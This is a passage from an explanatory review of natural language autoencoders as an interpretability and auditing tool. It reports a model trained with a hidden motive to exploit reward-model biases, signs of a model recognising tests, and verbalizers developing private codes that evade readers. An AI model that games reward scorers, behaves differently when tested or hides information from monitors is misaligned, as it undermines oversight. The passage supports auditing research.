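2. The *reconstructor*, which is a copy of the model cut off at the layer that h came from, reads z and produces a vector R(z).
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make ‖h − R(z)‖² small, and adjusts the reconstructor to make it smaller still.

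The reconstructor has to rebuild the activation h from the text alone, but the formula doesn't require that text to be readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking as it read a passage. In some early runs without this step, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. A penalty also limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its initial style. The finished NLAs for three Claude models explained 60% to 80% of the variance in activations.

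This is a little like meaning eliminativism, because features have no standing entries. But the descriptions are in English, whose words have standing meanings, and an auditor relies on the verbalizer using them in the ordinary way.

#### What auditors have found with descriptions

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model had learned from a fake academic study that the systems that score AI answers have certain biases, such as favouring recipes with chocolate, and it exploited them. An auditing agent had to find this motive, not just the odd behaviours it caused. The agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA and no access to the training data, and in under 3% without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools.

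The SAE in this comparison had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive that connected the behaviours. The researchers had trained both tools only on general data, so the SAE had little chance to learn an entry for such an unusual idea. The verbalizer had an advantage because it began as a copy of the audited model, whose weights already contained the fake study. At least 85% of the runs still failed. NLAs trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the motive.

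NLAs can also provide leads when auditors don't know what to look for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA descriptions suggested that, early on, the model represented the user as a Russian speaker despite the English prompt. Researchers followed this lead and found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

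*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that descriptions of a model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't report when asked. Qwen3-8B judged a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, it did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone, so these descriptions would add less for an auditor who can use such a model.

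Descriptions can predict the effects of changing an activation to some extent. In one example, an NLA's description indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to mention a mouse, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference between the two vectors to the original activation. The model then produced the new rhyme about half the time.

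#### Known errors

Many claims in the descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of those about the people or things it mentions and 24% of those about specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. They advise auditors to look for repeated themes, because claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

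An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading the text, but the most useful claims are about what the model thinks but doesn't write. For 26% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, the NLA suggested that Claude knew it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The figure generally fell when researchers made tests more realistic, and rose when they steered the model towards awareness of testing.

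In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the descriptions track some real difference between tests and ordinary use, but point out that a state representing an artificial style or a familiar test format would pass the same checks. The checks therefore support the claim that something in the activation differs, but give much weaker support to the claim that the model "knows" it is being tested.

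#### Whether good reconstruction shows that the text is true

It doesn't. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this with a simple argument. Let π be any consistent relabelling of the text, such as swapping "French" and "German" wherever they occur. Apply it to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor undo it before reading:

R_new(π(z)) = R(π⁻¹(π(z))) = R(z)

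The reconstructions and their scores are the same as before, but the NLA now describes a French text as German. Since both NLAs get the same scores, the scores can't show that either one is using English correctly.

Šekrst and Geld make the related point that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without correctly stating what the activation does. In the same way, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without summarizing it.

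The experiments suggest that this is a practical problem. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B whose initial training used deliberately false descriptions. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal one's claims were plausible. One likely reason for the small gap in variance explained is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose initial training used only the paragraph about the last word reached 67%.

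Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false ones and measured whether reconstruction got worse. It clearly did for only about 2% of them. That figure underestimates how many claims matter, because a control test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstruction score seems to depend mostly on the general subject.

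Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial data, where the content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer used some false wording that its reconstructor had learned to rely on. The same wording helped a separately trained reconstructor much less. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in their NLAs, because reconstruction stayed good after they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. But a paraphrase usually keeps a false claim intact, so this test could miss a code carried by the claims themselves.

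Denamganaï tested whether a reader can use the descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. A score of 0% is no better than reading shuffled evidence, and 100% is perfect. For Qwen2.5-7B, readers scored 58% to 74% at identifying which conversation an activation came from. When a language model had to use the descriptions to pick the true account from close variants with one or two false details, it scored only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. The same reader scored 92% to 100% with the transcript.

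That test used facts that anyone could find in the transcript. A harder test was to determine whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Denamganaï's linear probe could detect this from the activation, but readers of the descriptions recovered little of it. For this question, at least, the probe's fixed direction was more useful than a new description of each activation. Bazzani and Mossing also had trouble getting information about hints from NLAs and suggested that activations may contain little of it. Denamganaï's result is evidence that some activations do contain it and that the verbalizer leaves it out, though the two studies used different models.

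#### Attempts to fix the errors

Bazzani and Mossing made the descriptions more accurate by rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones in a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, much like overly broad feature labels.

Training for longer isn't a reliable fix. Scores on every test rose early on, but those for identifying a book's period and for mentioning a plausible method for a maths problem later fell while reconstruction was still improving. An auditor who chose the version with the best reconstruction could therefore get a worse tool.

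They also tried describing the average of several activations, so that a long transcript would need fewer descriptions. As with Wang and colleagues' chunks, whether this helps depends on how widely the information is spread. As the averaging window grew, a secret word that the model was hiding became harder to recover, but signs that the model represented a result as invented became easier to find, until the window was longer than the invented passage.

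### Costs and likely users

| Unit | Recurs after retraining | Predicts activity | Predicts effects | Failures are visible | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label | Depends on the feature | Fairly well on familiar text | Often poorly | Rarely | The whole dictionary, often most of the variance |
| Label with tested range | Depends on the feature | With known error rates, in tested contexts | Only if someone tests them | Yes, in tested contexts | Only the features tested |
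| Rule | Depends on the feature | Only if the rule covers it | Well, if the rule is right | Yes, if the rule is precise | Only features with a known rule |
| Group or subspace | Sometimes when its members don't | Only after someone maps it | For some features | Rarely | Can be large but uninformative |
| Passage feature | Not established | Well for some broad concepts | Some evidence from steering | Partly, by reading the passage | The average, not each token |
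| Fresh description | The wording changes each time | No fixed unit to predict | Sometimes | For claims about the text | 60% to 80% of variance, which doesn't measure truth |

Bare labels are by far the cheapest, at about $200 for a million features, and suit a developer looking for leads in a very large number of transcripts. The reference atlas would spread that cost over many models, since Wu and Che reuse its labels as hypotheses to check. A regulator deciding whether to rely on a monitor would find a label with a tested range more useful, but would have to pay for hundreds of cases with known answers in each kind of context.

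A researcher has to spend time on a rule for each feature, which makes sense when debugging one important behaviour. Establishing a subspace takes several training runs and mainly helps researchers compare dictionaries. Passage features need a new SAE but take little compute to run after that, and would suit someone searching long documents for a subject or a style of reasoning.

Writing a new description for each activation takes the most compute. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens per activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. This method best suits an investigator who has one puzzling transcript, no hypothesis yet, and time to check what the descriptions suggest.
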